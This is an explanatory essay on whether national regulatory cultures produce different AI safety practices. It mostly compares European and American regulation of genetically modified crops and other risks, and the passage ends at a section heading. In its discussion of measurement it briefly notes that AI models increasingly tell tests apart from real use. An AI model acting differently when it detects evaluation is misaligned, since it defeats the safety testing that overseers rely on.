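# Do National Regulatory Cultures Produce Different AI Safety Practices?

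## What a regulatory culture is and what would count as a difference in AI safety

Governments differ in how they handle dangerous technologies, and since the 1980s scholars of law and politics have argued over whether those differences reflect lasting national traits. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. Commentators often describe Europe as precautionary, the United States as market-driven and China as state-led, and use these labels to predict how companies in each place will build, test and restrict their AI systems. Whether these predictions hold is far from clear. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI models and found that the one from Mistral, a French company under the strictest general AI law in force, did worse than several American and Chinese rivals.

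A single score like that proves very little because it may reflect the law, the company, the particular model or the test. Using it as evidence for or against the labels requires knowing what a regulatory culture is, how it could affect a model, and what pattern of scores would reveal that effect.

### Culture, style and the rival explanations

*What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?* (Kagan, 1988), a review of the political scientist David Vogel's book on environmental regulation in Britain and the United States, discusses disputes over damaged cargo in Rotterdam and New York. The law on who pays is virtually the same in both cities because both countries follow an international convention. Yet a Dutch shipping representative told Kagan that a dispute in New York costs far more in lawyers' bills, and that the parties there press their claims harder.

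A regulatory style is the observable way officials regulate, such as whether they act before or after harm occurs and whether they cooperate with companies or confront them. A regulatory culture is the set of lasting habits and assumptions by which a country's officials, firms, experts and public decide what counts as a risk, who must prove what, and how to enforce the rules. Culture is one possible cause of style, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Regulatory Culture*, Meidinger (1987) observed that scholars had taken up the concept because they could not make sense of much regulatory activity without it, although its meaning remained unclear.

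In *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, Jasanoff (2013) treats the national element of a regulatory culture as the way a country produces and tests the knowledge behind public decisions. American regulators tend to establish facts through adversarial proceedings and aim at objective "sound science". German advisory bodies negotiate among the major organised interests and aim at reasoning that others can retrace. In the United States, the right to take part usually comes from a personal stake in the matter, while in some other countries it comes from membership of a union, professional society or similar body. These habits help explain why agencies that relied on the same science about industrial chemicals reached different assessments of the risk.

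Institutions, interests and market size are strong alternatives to culture as explanations for differences in regulation. Kagan notes that Americans bring more medical malpractice suits than the British and have plain reasons to do so: the lawyer advances the costs, the loser does not pay the winner's expenses, and expert witnesses are available for a fee. These institutional differences could explain the gap even if Americans do not think differently about law. Federalism has similar effects, because Congress often relies on state officials to carry out federal statutes, and supporters of a statute who distrust those officials write in a right to sue. Interests, meaning who gains and who loses from a rule, also matter. In a study of fifty state-level job-safety agencies that Kagan cites, the best predictor of tough enforcement was the strength of organised labour in the state. Market size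 matters too, because a government with hundreds of millions of consumers can set terms for foreign companies that a small country with identical habits cannot.

Timing is perhaps the biggest problem for a cultural explanation, because a lasting habit is a poor explanation for a sudden change. The adversarial American style that Vogel described largely emerged in the twenty years before Kagan wrote, after some eighty years in which state and local regulators had mostly cooperated with industry. Kagan attributes the style mainly to a fragmented political structure that gives organised groups many points of access, though he grants that such a structure also encourages a certain kind of legal culture.

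### The basic terms of AI safety

AI safety practice is what a developer does to find, reduce, disclose and respond to the dangers of its systems, as distinct from what the law requires or the company promises. Most of the evidence concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time.

Much of their safety work consists of model evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. An evaluator might check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Many tests produce an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the tester gets a harmful result from the model, so a lower rate is safer. Developers often report these results in a system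 card, a document that accompanies a new system and describes its abilities, weaknesses and safeguards.

In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such plans assume that the developer keeps some control over the model. A developer largely gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, without the filters that the developer runs on its servers.

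### From a culture to the behaviour of a system

If national culture shapes AI safety through law, then culture must influence the legal text, regulators must enforce it, companies must change how they test and release models in response, and those changes must make the models behave more safely. Culture might also affect safety without any law, through the assumptions of a company's engineers and managers. Each step in the legal route can fail, and there is already an example of each failure in AI.

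A country's rules may not match the label given to its regulatory culture. China's first policy framework for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools instead of only answering questions, is in places milder than the close official control that the label "state-led" suggests. According to Bisconti and colleagues, officials reserve filing, testing and recalls for sensitive sectors, and rely on self-assessment and industry self-regulation for lower-risk uses such as office work.

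The European Union has a clear gap between the text of its rules and their enforcement. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers can show that they meet these duties through the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, and companies that signed it had another year before enforcement began.

Companies can also adopt safety practices without any enforcement. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most risk management of this kind was voluntary. A good framework in a country with a strict law is therefore not necessarily a result of that law.

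The last link, between what a company does and how its system behaves, is weaker than one might expect. Bisconti and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, in two software environments. The attack success rate was 23.1% in the researchers' own software and 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex tool. The lower rate was not a clear gain in safety, because the model also seldom completed harmless edits in the Codex tool.

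Researchers can measure something at every link, but no single measure covers the whole chain.

| Link | What researchers can measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Survey answers about values; the procedures by which agencies settle disputed facts | Whether officials and engineers act on those values; other causes at work beside them |
| Legal text | Whether a rule exists, what instrument it uses, how strict its limits are | Whether anyone applies it |
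| Enforcement | Inspections, fines, prosecutions, refused registrations | Pressure that officials exert in private |
| Company practice | Safety frameworks, system cards, records of testing | Unpublished work; promises that the company does not keep |
| System behaviour | Attack success rates and other test scores | Harm in real use; behaviour that changes when a model detects a test |

Culture is the hardest of these to measure without circular reasoning. Someone who infers from the AI Act that Europe is precautionary cannot then use European precaution to explain the Act. The evidence for the culture has to come from elsewhere, preferably from before the law. Kagan points out a related problem in Vogel, who in a single paragraph treats legalistic regulation and the hostility of American business as explanations for each other.

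Counts of enforcement can also mislead. In Vogel's study, British pollution inspectors almost never prosecuted, while American agencies prosecuted more often than those of any other industrial democracy, yet Vogel found no clear evidence that either country's environmental policies were more effective. For AI systems, Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

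### Differences between countries and within them

Even with good measurements, a difference between three countries' average scores is not enough to establish a national difference. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) state that a country can stand for a culture only if variation within each country is small and variation between countries is large. They pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. The same test applies to regulators and AI companies, but the 80% figure does not carry over directly, because those studies mostly surveyed individuals about their values rather than examining how organizations behave.

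The invented example below has three countries with three developers each. Each number is a developer's attack success rate in per cent.

| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 28, 30, 32 | 38, 40, 42 | 48, 50, 52 | 96% |
| Case B | 5, 30, 55 | 10, 40, 70 | 20, 50, 80 | 11% |
| Country average in both cases | 30 | 40 | 50 | |

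The national averages are identical in the two cases, so a league table of countries would look the same. The share in the last column is one sum divided by another. The first is the sum of the squared distances of each country's average from the overall mean of 40, counted once for each developer in that country, which is 600 in both cases. The second is the sum of the squared distances of the nine individual scores from 40, which is 624 in case A and 5,450 in case B.

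The two cases mean very different things for a customer or a regulator. In case A, any developer from X is safer than any developer from Z. In case B, that is true of only six of the nine possible pairings, and the worst developer in the "safest" country scores 55 while the best in the "riskiest" scores 20. The gap between the averages might still be real in case B, but three developers per country are far too few to distinguish it from chance. If a country or region has only one developer in the sample, as Europe did in the test by Bisconti and colleagues, its average is that company's score, and the spread among its developers can't be measured.

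Wide variation within a country also occurs outside AI. Kagan describes how one American federal agency enforced one law on restoring strip mines. In the Appalachians, where inspectors dealt with many small and marginal firms, they worked by the book and punished violations. On the Western plains, where inspectors dealt with a few large corporations, they issued far fewer citations. *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?* suggests that organisations, including companies, have more room to differ from one another than people typically recognise.

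### Convergence of texts, of practice and of results

Differences between countries may also be shrinking over time, which is called convergence. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure it as a fall in the standard deviation, the usual statistic for how far values spread around their mean. They treat the direction of change separately. Countries can become more alike whether their rules grow stricter or laxer. A race to the bottom, in which governments loosen rules to compete for investment or a technological lead, may also produce convergence.

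In AI, legal texts, company practice and results (how safely the systems behave) can converge separately. Two governments might adopt the same clause on testing while only one of them pays for inspectors, so that the texts converge but practice does not. Holzinger and Knill call the adoption of a programme "a poor predictor of its implementation". Developers under different laws might all run the same tests because the same large customers ask for them, and their models might still differ in how often they fail. Different methods can also produce similar results, if Vogel was right that Britain and the United States made comparable progress against pollution by drastically different means.

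Whether a researcher finds convergence can depend on how they count pairs of countries that both lack a policy. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, compared 40 environmental policies in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. Similarity fell from 82% to 74% of the possible maximum if such pairs counted as alike, but rose from 3% to 65% if they counted as unlike. Holzinger prefers the latter count because these countries were plainly building up similar sets of laws from almost nothing. Anyone who compares AI laws faces the same choice, because many countries have yet to pass one. Outliers can also distort the result. In Holzinger's data on zinc discharges, Mexico alone was enough to make the standard measure indicate divergence in the 1990s, while the core group of countries was moving closer together. Because there are so few frontier developers, one laggard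 could similarly distort a comparison of AI companies.

### Four views of national difference

There are four views on how much national culture explains differences in AI safety practice, and they are partly compatible. The first is that national culture is decisive, because habits of judging risk persist from one technology to the next, so developers in Europe, the United States and China will come to do measurably different safety work. The second is that national reputations are misleading, because they rest on a few famous cases and a country that is strict about one danger is often lax about another. The third is that industry and company matter more than country, so two developers in the same city may differ more than the averages of two continents. The fourth is that markets will make practices alike, because a company that sells its models everywhere will often find one standard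 cheaper than several.

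## The view that national culture decides, and the evidence from genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are among the strongest cases for the view that national culture decides how a country treats a risky technology. In the 1980s, governments had to decide how to regulate genetic engineering, the alteration of an organism's genes. Officials in Washington, London and Bonn read much the same molecular biology, yet they described the technology differently and wrote different rules for it. Forty years later, American farmers plant modified seed on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land, while modified maize in the European Union covers only about 730 square kilometres.

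### Civic epistemology

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, stated this view most fully in *Designs on Nature* (2005). The book's main idea is civic epistemology, which Jasanoff defines in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. Roughly, it is what people in a country need to see before they believe an official who says something is safe.

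The American preference for "sound science" and the German preference for reasoning negotiated among organised groups are both civic epistemologies in this sense. The British rely more on facts that anyone could in principle check, and on experienced advisers whom they trust to judge the public good. Jasanoff calls the American ideal a "view from nowhere" because it tries to keep politics out of the facts. She calls the British and German ideals two versions of a "view from everywhere".

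These expectations matter most where the science is uncertain. A modified maize plant is like ordinary maize in some ways and new in others, and no experiment can settle which description a regulator should use. Officials tend to choose the one their own institutions can defend in public. Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, identifies a different choice in each of the three countries. American officials saw modified crops as products, so they examined whether the finished plant was harmful. British officials saw a new process, and considered its use reason enough for scrutiny. Germans saw a programme that joined science, technology and the state, and they wanted legislation to cover all of it.

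| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials framed genetic engineering | A stream of products | A new process | A programme joining science, technology and the state |
| Whose word counts | The most technically qualified experts | Experienced "safe hands" | Representatives of recognised institutions |
| What steers innovation | The market | Expert bodies | Legislation |
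| Who holds decision-makers to account | Courts | Parliament and administrators | The legislature |

Besides crops, Jasanoff compares abortion, assisted reproduction and stem cells, and finds a similar pattern in each. American fertility clinics largely decide for themselves which embryo tests to offer. Britain set up a national authority in 1990 to license every clinic. In the same year Germany banned surrogacy and allowed doctors to create only as many embryos as they would implant, up to three.

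This claim is more specific than the familiar one that Europe is precautionary. When Jasanoff wrote, Britain had the most permissive stem-cell policy in Europe but was also the most reluctant of the three countries she studied to accept genetically modified crops. A general British preference for caution cannot explain both. Her explanation is that the public still trusted the licensing authority for embryo research but no longer trusted the experts who advised the agriculture ministry.

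Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers the best-known version of the view for digital technology in *Digital Empires* (2023), where she describes three models. The American model is driven by markets and rests on faith in private innovation and suspicion of government. The Chinese model is driven by the state, which promotes technology for economic growth and uses it to keep political control. Under the European model, which is driven by rights, public authorities are responsible for protecting individuals' rights and democratic institutions from powerful companies.

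The three models suggest that American AI developers will largely choose their own safety tests, that Chinese developers will put most effort into preventing what the state fears, such as politically unwelcome output, and that developers in Europe will put more effort into documentation and protecting users' rights. Bradford's claim is weaker than Jasanoff's, because she combines values with economic interests and political power in her models, which she does not treat as permanent. She argues that the American model is losing support even in the United States.

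### How the rules on crops came apart

The American rules date from 1986, when the White House issued the Coordinated Framework, a policy under which existing agencies would regulate biotechnology with the statutes they already had. Congress passed no law specifically on genetic modification. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided to class modified foods as generally safe unless they differed significantly from other foods in structure, according to *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), a comparison by the International Risk Governance Center in Lausanne. Jasanoff points out that supporters of the framework had to present the technique as both a familiar extension of plant breeding and a revolution in it.

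In 1990, by contrast, the European Community adopted directives that required review whenever genetic engineering was used, whatever the product. A company that wanted to market a modified seed applied to one national authority, and other member states could object and force a vote.

For several years this made little practical difference. Vogel argues that the European standards of 1990 did not differ substantially from the American ones. In *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, Vogel (2003) dates the real change to 1996, when the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably passed to humans, after years of insisting that beef was safe. The first genetically modified soybeans from America reached European ports a few months later. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of people in Britain who strongly opposed genetically modified food rose from 29%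 to 40%.

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in late 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any more approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Vogel reports that the EU had still approved no new modified seed by September 2002. By then it had authorised eighteen crops in total for import or cultivation, while the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) alone had issued fifty approvals.

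The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Jasanoff and several colleagues submitted a brief urging the WTO panel to check only that European governments had deliberated properly. They argued that little was known about modified crops and there was even less agreement on how to regulate them, so no single method of risk assessment should override the others. The panel was not persuaded, and ruled in 2006 that the EU had kept up a de facto moratorium from 1999 to 2003, which had caused undue delay, and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether modified food was safe, or on whether the EU could require approval in advance.

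Approvals for import had already resumed in 2004 and continue today. The European Commission authorised another modified maize for the market in September 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP51291* (2025). In 2015, however, the EU stopped seeking a common policy on cultivation and let each member state restrict or ban modified crops on its own territory. Only nine countries and the Belgian region of Flanders chose not to opt out, according to Guerrero's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), a USDA report on Spain.

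### What farmers planted

The gap in results is enormous.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | Modified varieties on 25% of the area in 2000, 40% in 2003 and 92% in 2026 | One modified maize approved for growing; about 70,000 hectares in 2024 |
| Soybeans | Herbicide-tolerant varieties on 17% of the area in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 95% in 2026 | No modified soybean approved for growing |

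The early maize figures come from USDA's *Adoption of genetically engineered corn in the United States, by trait, 2000–24*, and the early soybean figures come from its *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. The 2026 figures come from High Plains Journal's *Corn planted acreage down 3% while soybeans up 5%* (2026), which reports on USDA's June survey of about 90,000 farm operators. The European area comes from Anses, the French food safety agency. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026) puts the worldwide area of modified crops planted in 2025 at 216 million hectares, so the EU's share is about 0.03%.

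Within Europe, however, practice varies under the same law. Spain had 69,411 of the EU's 70,317 hectares of genetically modified crops in 2024, and Portugal had the rest. All of it was MON810, a maize that makes a protein poisonous to the corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into the stalks. Most of the Spanish area lies in the Ebro valley, where the insect is endemic. The other seven countries that kept cultivation legal grow none. The reason may be the lack of a useful seed, since farmers without corn borers gain little from MON810.

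Spain's planting of modified maize has also risen and fallen for reasons that have little to do with culture. ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013), from an organisation that promotes biotech crops, put the area at 138,543 hectares, nearly a third of the country's maize. By 2022 the share had fallen to 16%, according to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors modified crops. Guerrero attributes the limits on planting to scarce irrigation water, high input costs and an obsolete seed. The European approval system probably contributed to the seed problem, since Monsanto, which makes MON810, said in 2013 that it would stop seeking approval to grow new modified crops in the EU.

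European caution is also narrower than the planting figures suggest. Spain's livestock farms depend on large imports of modified soybeans and maize from the Americas. Food manufacturers have removed most modified ingredients to avoid declaring them on labels. Europeans therefore eat meat from animals raised on modified feed but rarely see food labelled as genetically modified.

American permissiveness has limits too. IRGC notes that Marin County in California banned the growing of modified crops and that Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014. The Food and Drug Administration approved a genetically engineered salmon only in 2015, almost twenty years after the company first submitted data, and Congress then barred its sale until the agency published labelling guidelines. The agency had found the fish as safe and nutritious as ordinary farmed salmon, so a country that judged every product only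 on its measured risks would probably have approved it sooner.

### Gene editing and the European law of 2026

New genomic techniques, as the EU calls them, let a breeder make small changes at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA, or insert genes from plants it could naturally cross with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants whose own DNA had been altered with these techniques fell under the existing law on genetically modified organisms, even where conventional breeding might have produced the same plant.

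The EU has since changed that law through Regulation 2026/1388, which Parliament and the member states adopted on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules still cover these plants until then.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the two categories that the regulation creates. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once a check confirms that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from most of the law on genetically modified organisms, though its seed must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. These still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label, and member states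 may ban their cultivation.

The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) interprets this as a move towards judging gene-edited plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made them. That is close to the American principle of 1986, so the legal texts have converged to some extent. The law may change farming much less. A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit, and those two traits account for most of the modified crops that Americans grow. Older modified crops with genes from unrelated species, such as MON810, stay under the old rules. The new law might give Europe gene-edited wheat or potatoes, but it will not make European maize and soybean farming more like American farming.

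### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the cultural view needs five premises.

1. Each country has lasting habits of testing public claims to knowledge, and an observer can describe them without looking at the decision they are meant to explain.
2. When a technology is new and its risks are uncertain, officials frame it in line with those habits.
3. The framing determines how strict the rules become.
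4. The rules change what producers do.
5. The same habits will govern AI.

The crop case supports the fourth premise well. American farmers can legally buy herbicide-tolerant soybeans and French farmers cannot, and differences in soil or taste would not produce 95% adoption in one country and none in the other. But the seven countries where modified maize is legal but not grown show that permission alone does not lead farmers to plant a crop.

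The second premise has reasonable support. The American policy of 1986 and the European directives of 1990 framed the technology differently before there was any commercial harvest to protect. Vogel observes that the two sets of standards were at first much alike, but this weakens the premise less than it seems to, because Europe had built a separate approval procedure for modified organisms, with a vote for each government, and the United States had not. When the public turned against modified food, European politicians could halt that procedure, while American politicians would have needed a new law to get the same result. On this reading, the framing made the standstill possible but did not cause it.

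The third premise is the weakest. Jasanoff helped to establish that in the 1970s and early 1980s the same adversarial American process, with the same demand for formal scientific proof, in many cases led to earlier regulation of suspected carcinogens than Europe's more cooperative approach did. Since the same civic epistemology has gone with strict rules on pesticides and lenient ones on modified seed, it cannot by itself determine how strict the rules are. A defender of the premise could reply that American biologists and companies agreed early on that modified crops were nothing special, so a system that defers to "sound science" approved them. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on what the experts happened to agree about.

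If so, culture predicts the form of a safety decision better than its strictness. For AI, culture would help predict what sort of evidence a developer must produce and whom it must convince, but would leave open how often its models fail a safety test.

### The charge of circular reasoning

The first premise can be criticised as circular when the only evidence that Germans dislike ungoverned technology is Germany's strict laws about it. Jasanoff's broad definition of political culture increases this risk. It covers every regular way in which a country reaches decisions that bind its members, including litigiousness, unwritten codes and institutionalised ways of reasoning. Because this definition includes institutions, no finding about the effects of courts or voting rules could count as evidence against the cultural explanation.

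Jasanoff's treatment of American stem-cell policy illustrates this. In her scheme, the United States encourages experiments and lets the market determine which succeed, yet President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells. She answers that Bush was holding an electoral coalition together and selling the rhetoric of "life" to voters as a political commodity. That may well be historically accurate, but if a restriction on research also counts as an expression of market culture, it is hard to imagine an American policy that would not count.

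There are three possible replies, of differing strength. One is that the pattern recurs across issues. Someone who had studied only Germany's 1990 embryo law might have guessed the character of its 2004 law on modified crops, which set up a national register, limited the land available and made growers pay for contaminating their neighbours' fields. This supports the cultural view, although Jasanoff drew the comparison after both laws existed.

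A better reply is that some of the evidence predates the crops. By the mid-1980s, a decade before the first big commercial plantings, scholars studying chemicals and pollution had described the adversarial American style and the more cooperative European one. So the charge of circularity fails against the claim that countries argue about risk differently.

The third reply is to test Jasanoff's scheme against gene editing, which reached plant breeders years after she published her account in 2005. The results are mixed. The European court's 2018 ruling fits the idea that Europeans regulate the process, though the judges were interpreting a 2001 law, so the ruling may reflect legal inertia more than culture. The EU's 2026 regulation fits less well. Britain is the most awkward case, because Jasanoff describes it as the country that focuses on process, yet in 2023 the UK Parliament exempted "precision-bred"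 plants in England from the rules on modified organisms, three years before the EU adopted its own reform. A UK Government memorandum (2026) explains that such plants still cannot be sold or grown in Northern Ireland. This difference within the country comes from the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit trade agreement that keeps Northern Ireland under many EU rules for goods, rather than from civic epistemology.

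A defender of the theory could still cite the herbicide exclusion, the seed labels and the organic ban as signs that the European habit survives, and may be right. But gene editing can't test the theory if both the strict ruling and the looser law count as support for it.

### Trade, food scares and retailers

Other explanations account for much of the same evidence. In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), the political scientist Thomas Bernauer explains the split between Europe and the United States mainly through organised interests. European campaigners could threaten the reputations of supermarkets and food brands, which had little to gain from modified ingredients and so stopped supporting the biotechnology industry. American farmers, processors and seed companies stayed united. The EU's voting rules then let the governments most opposed to modified crops pull the others towards stricter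 policy.

Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, in *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), treat culture as one cause among several. They argue that interests, institutions, ideas and chance events such as mad cow disease combined to set the two systems on separate paths, and that each then became hard to change. Vogel also stresses the food scares, along with growing political support for strict regulation and the EU's expanding powers. He adds that Europe and the United States swapped regulatory styles over modified crops. American officials worked quietly with industry, as European officials once had, while European policy became public and contentious, as American policy typically had been. The swap took less than twenty years, so it is another change too sudden for lasting habits to explain well.

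Jasanoff rejects two of the rival explanations outright, protectionism and public ignorance. She argues that European governments often supported imports of modified crops and met resistance from their own citizens. She also argues that there was no persuasive evidence that Europeans knew less than Americans, most of whom did not realise that modified maize was already in their food.

The food scares are harder to dismiss because they explain the timing, which culture does not. Jasanoff accepts that the mad cow crisis changed British policy. Britain responded with a broad advisory commission and a national debate called *GM Nation?*, and she thinks culture shaped the form of that response even though it did not cause the crisis. Germany also gives her some support, because it passed one of the stricter laws without a public outcry on the British scale.

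The United States had its own scare in 2000, when StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells and led to large recalls. Planting of modified crops still kept rising. This could be because Americans trusted their regulators more or because the scare was milder, so the comparison can't establish whether culture made the difference. About a hundred Europeans had died of the human form of mad cow disease by the time Vogel wrote, while nobody is known to have died from StarLink.

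### A case chosen because it differs

Genetically modified crops became the standard example of how European and American regulation differ because the difference was large and caused a trade dispute. IRGC calls choosing examples this way sample selection bias, and cites research on a random sample of risks that found Europe and the United States about equally precautionary on average since 1970. It also quotes Kagan and Lee Axelrad's remark that their own case studies "cannot support unqualified generalisations" about national legal systems.

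Choosing a case where outcomes diverge is still defensible for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know how culture might affect regulation has to look at such cases. They can show that culture sometimes matters and how, but not how often, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely AI is to turn out like modified maize rather than like the many risks that the two sides treat much the same.

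AI is also less tied to one country than a crop is, which bears on the fifth premise. A field lies under one government, which can see what grows there and order the farmer to plough it up. Austria could therefore insist on deciding for itself which technologies to accept, and keep modified crops off its soil whatever its neighbours thought. A developer in Paris or Hangzhou can train a model under one country's law and offer it in dozens of others, so it has to weigh its home country's habits against the demands of every market it sells to.

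## The view that national reputations mislead, and the evidence from counting regulated risks

Europe's reputation for caution owes a lot to a few famous disputes, such as the one over genetically modified crops. People who think national reputations mislead point out that these disputes are not a random sample. Their best evidence is a study in which researchers listed almost 3,000 risks, picked 100 at random, and checked whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules in each year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found hardly any difference. The researchers were testing a claim by David Vogel, whose own account of the two sides changed considerably between 1986 and 2012.

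### Vogel's two accounts

In *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), Vogel compared how Britain and the United States controlled pollution. As Kagan summarises the book, American law set detailed national limits, with fixed deadlines and penalties of up to $25,000 a day. British statutes were short and broadly worded. The Alkali Inspectorate, Britain's main air pollution agency, usually settled its "presumptive limits" in private talks with the affected companies' technical staff, and local officials then worked out controls plant by plant.

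Britain and the United States differed much less in their results than in their rules. Fish returned to both the Thames and Lake Erie, and sulphur dioxide in the air fell sharply in both countries. Vogel attributed this to American rules losing much of their force in practice. Agencies found that they could not impose a uniform limit on plants with unusual costs, so they granted extensions and exemptions. Companies fought the strictest standards in court, sometimes for so long that the agency never got round to regulating other hazardous substances. In Britain, none of the executives Vogel interviewed could recall officials demanding anything unreasonable.

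In the mid-1980s, specialists regarded the United States as the stricter regulator. Melnick wrote in *Exceptional Regulation* (1986) that several recent studies, including Vogel's, had shown American regulation to be far more stringent than Western Europe's, despite the country's reputation for free markets and distrust of government.

By 2012 the reputations had changed, and Vogel argued in *The Politics of Precaution* that the rules had changed too, with Europe replacing America as the stricter regulator around 1990. In a summary for The Regulatory Review, he lists earlier American leads on pesticides, car exhaust, new drugs and ozone-depleting chemicals, and later European leads on beef hormones, antibiotics in animal feed, industrial chemicals and climate change.

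Vogel attributes the swap to several related causes. Europeans became more alarmed about risks than Americans did, and American politicians split along party lines over environmental laws that both parties had once supported. American procedures also increasingly guarded against restricting something harmless, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product before scientists have settled whether it is dangerous.

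### How to count caution

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested the idea of a swap on 100 risks drawn at random, rather than chosen because they were well known. They tried to find every study of risk perception and every published ranking of risks since 1970, which gave them 403 lists with 11,992 entries. They removed entries about other parts of the world, dropped some that no government could regulate (such as a friend not appreciating a gift) and merged duplicates. That left 2,878 distinct risks to draw from.

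Two of the researchers then independently scored each risk for each of the 35 years and settled disagreements by discussion. A year scored +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. A government that regulated a risk first counted as stricter until the other matched its rule. If Europe had restricted a chemical in 1980 and the United States had matched the restriction in 1990, Europe would have scored +1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, an average of about 0.29.

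The researchers also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3. They produced a second set of results, which they preferred, that gave doubtful scores less weight. If every score for the chemical had a confidence of 2, its average would fall from 0.29 to 0.19.

Across all 100 risks and 35 years, the average was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them, and neither differs significantly from zero. The margin of error on the weighted average runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1, so the sample was big enough to detect a large average difference if there had been one. Only two broad categories, recreation and "alcohol, tobacco and drugs", differed significantly in the weighted scores, and the United States was stricter in both.

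Relative strictness shifted modestly towards Europe after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the average rose by 0.06 with the weights and by 0.12 without them, which is equivalent to three and six risks out of 100, respectively, switching outright from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Even this shift is uncertain, because the change from 1989 to 2004 passed a lenient test of significance without the weights but failed it with them.

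The averages conceal a wide variety of histories.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21, including 5 complete reversals |
| Shift towards the United States | 14, including 1 complete reversal |
| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

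*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a later account of the same data, stresses that the two sides were equally strict on about a third of the risks, that about 20% showed a constant difference, and that only 5% showed the reversal that Vogel describes. The first figure is a little high, because for 12 of the 33 "equal" risks the researchers had found no information about regulation on either side and entered a tie by default. Without those 12, equal strictness was still the most common of the ten patterns into which they sorted the risks.

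### Why famous cases and a random sample disagree

Vogel's examples can all be accurate and still give the wrong overall picture. Five per cent of 2,878 risks is about 144, and if the sample is a fair guide, some 600 risks on the full list shifted towards Europe to some degree. An author could therefore find many examples of a reversal without mentioning the other risks. The same selection bias affects the crop case. The 5% figure is an estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% would make the reversal a minority pattern.

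Risks also become famous because governments disagree about them. Wiener (2003) argues in *Whose Precaution After All?* that Europe and the United States differ less in overall caution than in which risks they choose to worry about, and that these particular disagreements cause the visible conflicts. Journalists and trade lawyers have little reason to write about a chemical that both sides ban or both ignore.

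Trade probably skews the selection further. Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef cost American farmers money, so their government took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, as it later did over modified crops. Strict American rules did not always hurt exporters this way. After the outbreak of mad cow disease in Britain, the US Food and Drug Administration refused blood from anyone who had spent more than three months there between 1980 and 1996. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, a summary of the book of the same name, note that no study had shown that people could catch the human form of the disease from blood. The agency called the rule precautionary. The rule fits the definition at least as well as the beef ban does, but it never became a comparable trade dispute.

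The same authors describe how car regulation could support either reputation. American rules were stricter on soot and nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, while European policy did more to limit carbon dioxide. Diesel cars tend to emit more soot and nitrogen oxides but less carbon dioxide, and by 2010 they made up over half of new car sales in the EU and about 1% in the United States. Europeans would therefore seem more cautious to someone who studied only climate policy, and Americans to someone who studied only smog.

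The United States and Europe also each led on one atmospheric risk. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, gases that destroy ozone. Between 1974 and 1985 American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45%, while European consumption rose by 10%. Europe acted first and did more on greenhouse gases.

### Problems with the sample

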